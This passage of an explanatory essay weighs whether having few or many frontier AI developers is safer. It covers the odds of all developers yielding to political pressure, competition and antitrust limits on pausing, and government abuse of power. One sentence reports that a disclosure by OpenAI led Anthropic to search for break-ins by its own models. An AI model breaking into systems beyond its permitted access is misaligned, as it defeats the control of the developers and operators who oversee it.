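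Now suppose a president asks every developer to make its chatbot hide a scandal, and each has a 50% chance of agreeing. The chance that all of them agree is

0.5³ = 12.5% with three developers, and 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion, with thirty.

Adding developers raises the risk when one developer's failure is enough to cause the harm, and lowers it when the harm requires every developer to go along. This example uses invented numbers and treats developers as independent. In practice they copy each other's methods and respond to the same threats, so the difference between three developers and thirty would be smaller than in the example.

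The two views also make different assumptions:

| | Few developers | Many developers |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | One stolen or released model could do enormous harm, so there should be few to guard | Defenders with good models can keep up with attackers |
| Competition | Rivals push each other to cut safety work | Rivals expose each other's faults, and users can leave |
| Government | The supervisor is competent and honest | The government may abuse its power, so it should not be able to control AI through a few companies |

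Some evidence supports each view on competition. Sanders's office noted that leading developers have said they would pause if their models became too hard to operate safely, but argued that none had taken meaningful steps to do so. Kreps wonders whether permissive Chinese models will lead Anthropic and OpenAI to rethink their guardrails. In support of the other view, OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to look for break-ins by its own models.

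Having few developers doesn't by itself prevent a race, since two developers can compete as intensely as twenty. They would have to agree to slow down, and an agreement between competitors to hold back a product could break competition law unless the government allowed it. The case for having few developers therefore depends heavily on the government permitting such an agreement and enforcing it fairly.

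Recent experience should make people cautious about giving governments more power over AI developers. According to a timeline in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a federal court ruled in August 2026 that the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic as a security risk was unlawful retaliation. In that case, an independent court stopped a government that had misused its power over a developer. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed limits on AI research could let a government slow every company except a favoured one.

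Having many developers would be a poor substitute for courts like that. A government may find it easier to control thirty companies that all need the same ministry's permission than three that can appeal to a judge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that neither concentration nor wider diffusion is automatically safe, and that much depends on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions. This suggests that the ability to contest decisions should spread faster than the ability to build frontier AI. Chan and colleagues propose giving citizens and civil society timely access to AI good enough to detect, document and contest the misuse of AI. A newspaper or legal charity could then investigate a government or developer using tools comparable to theirs, and nobody would have to publish the weights of a dangerous model.
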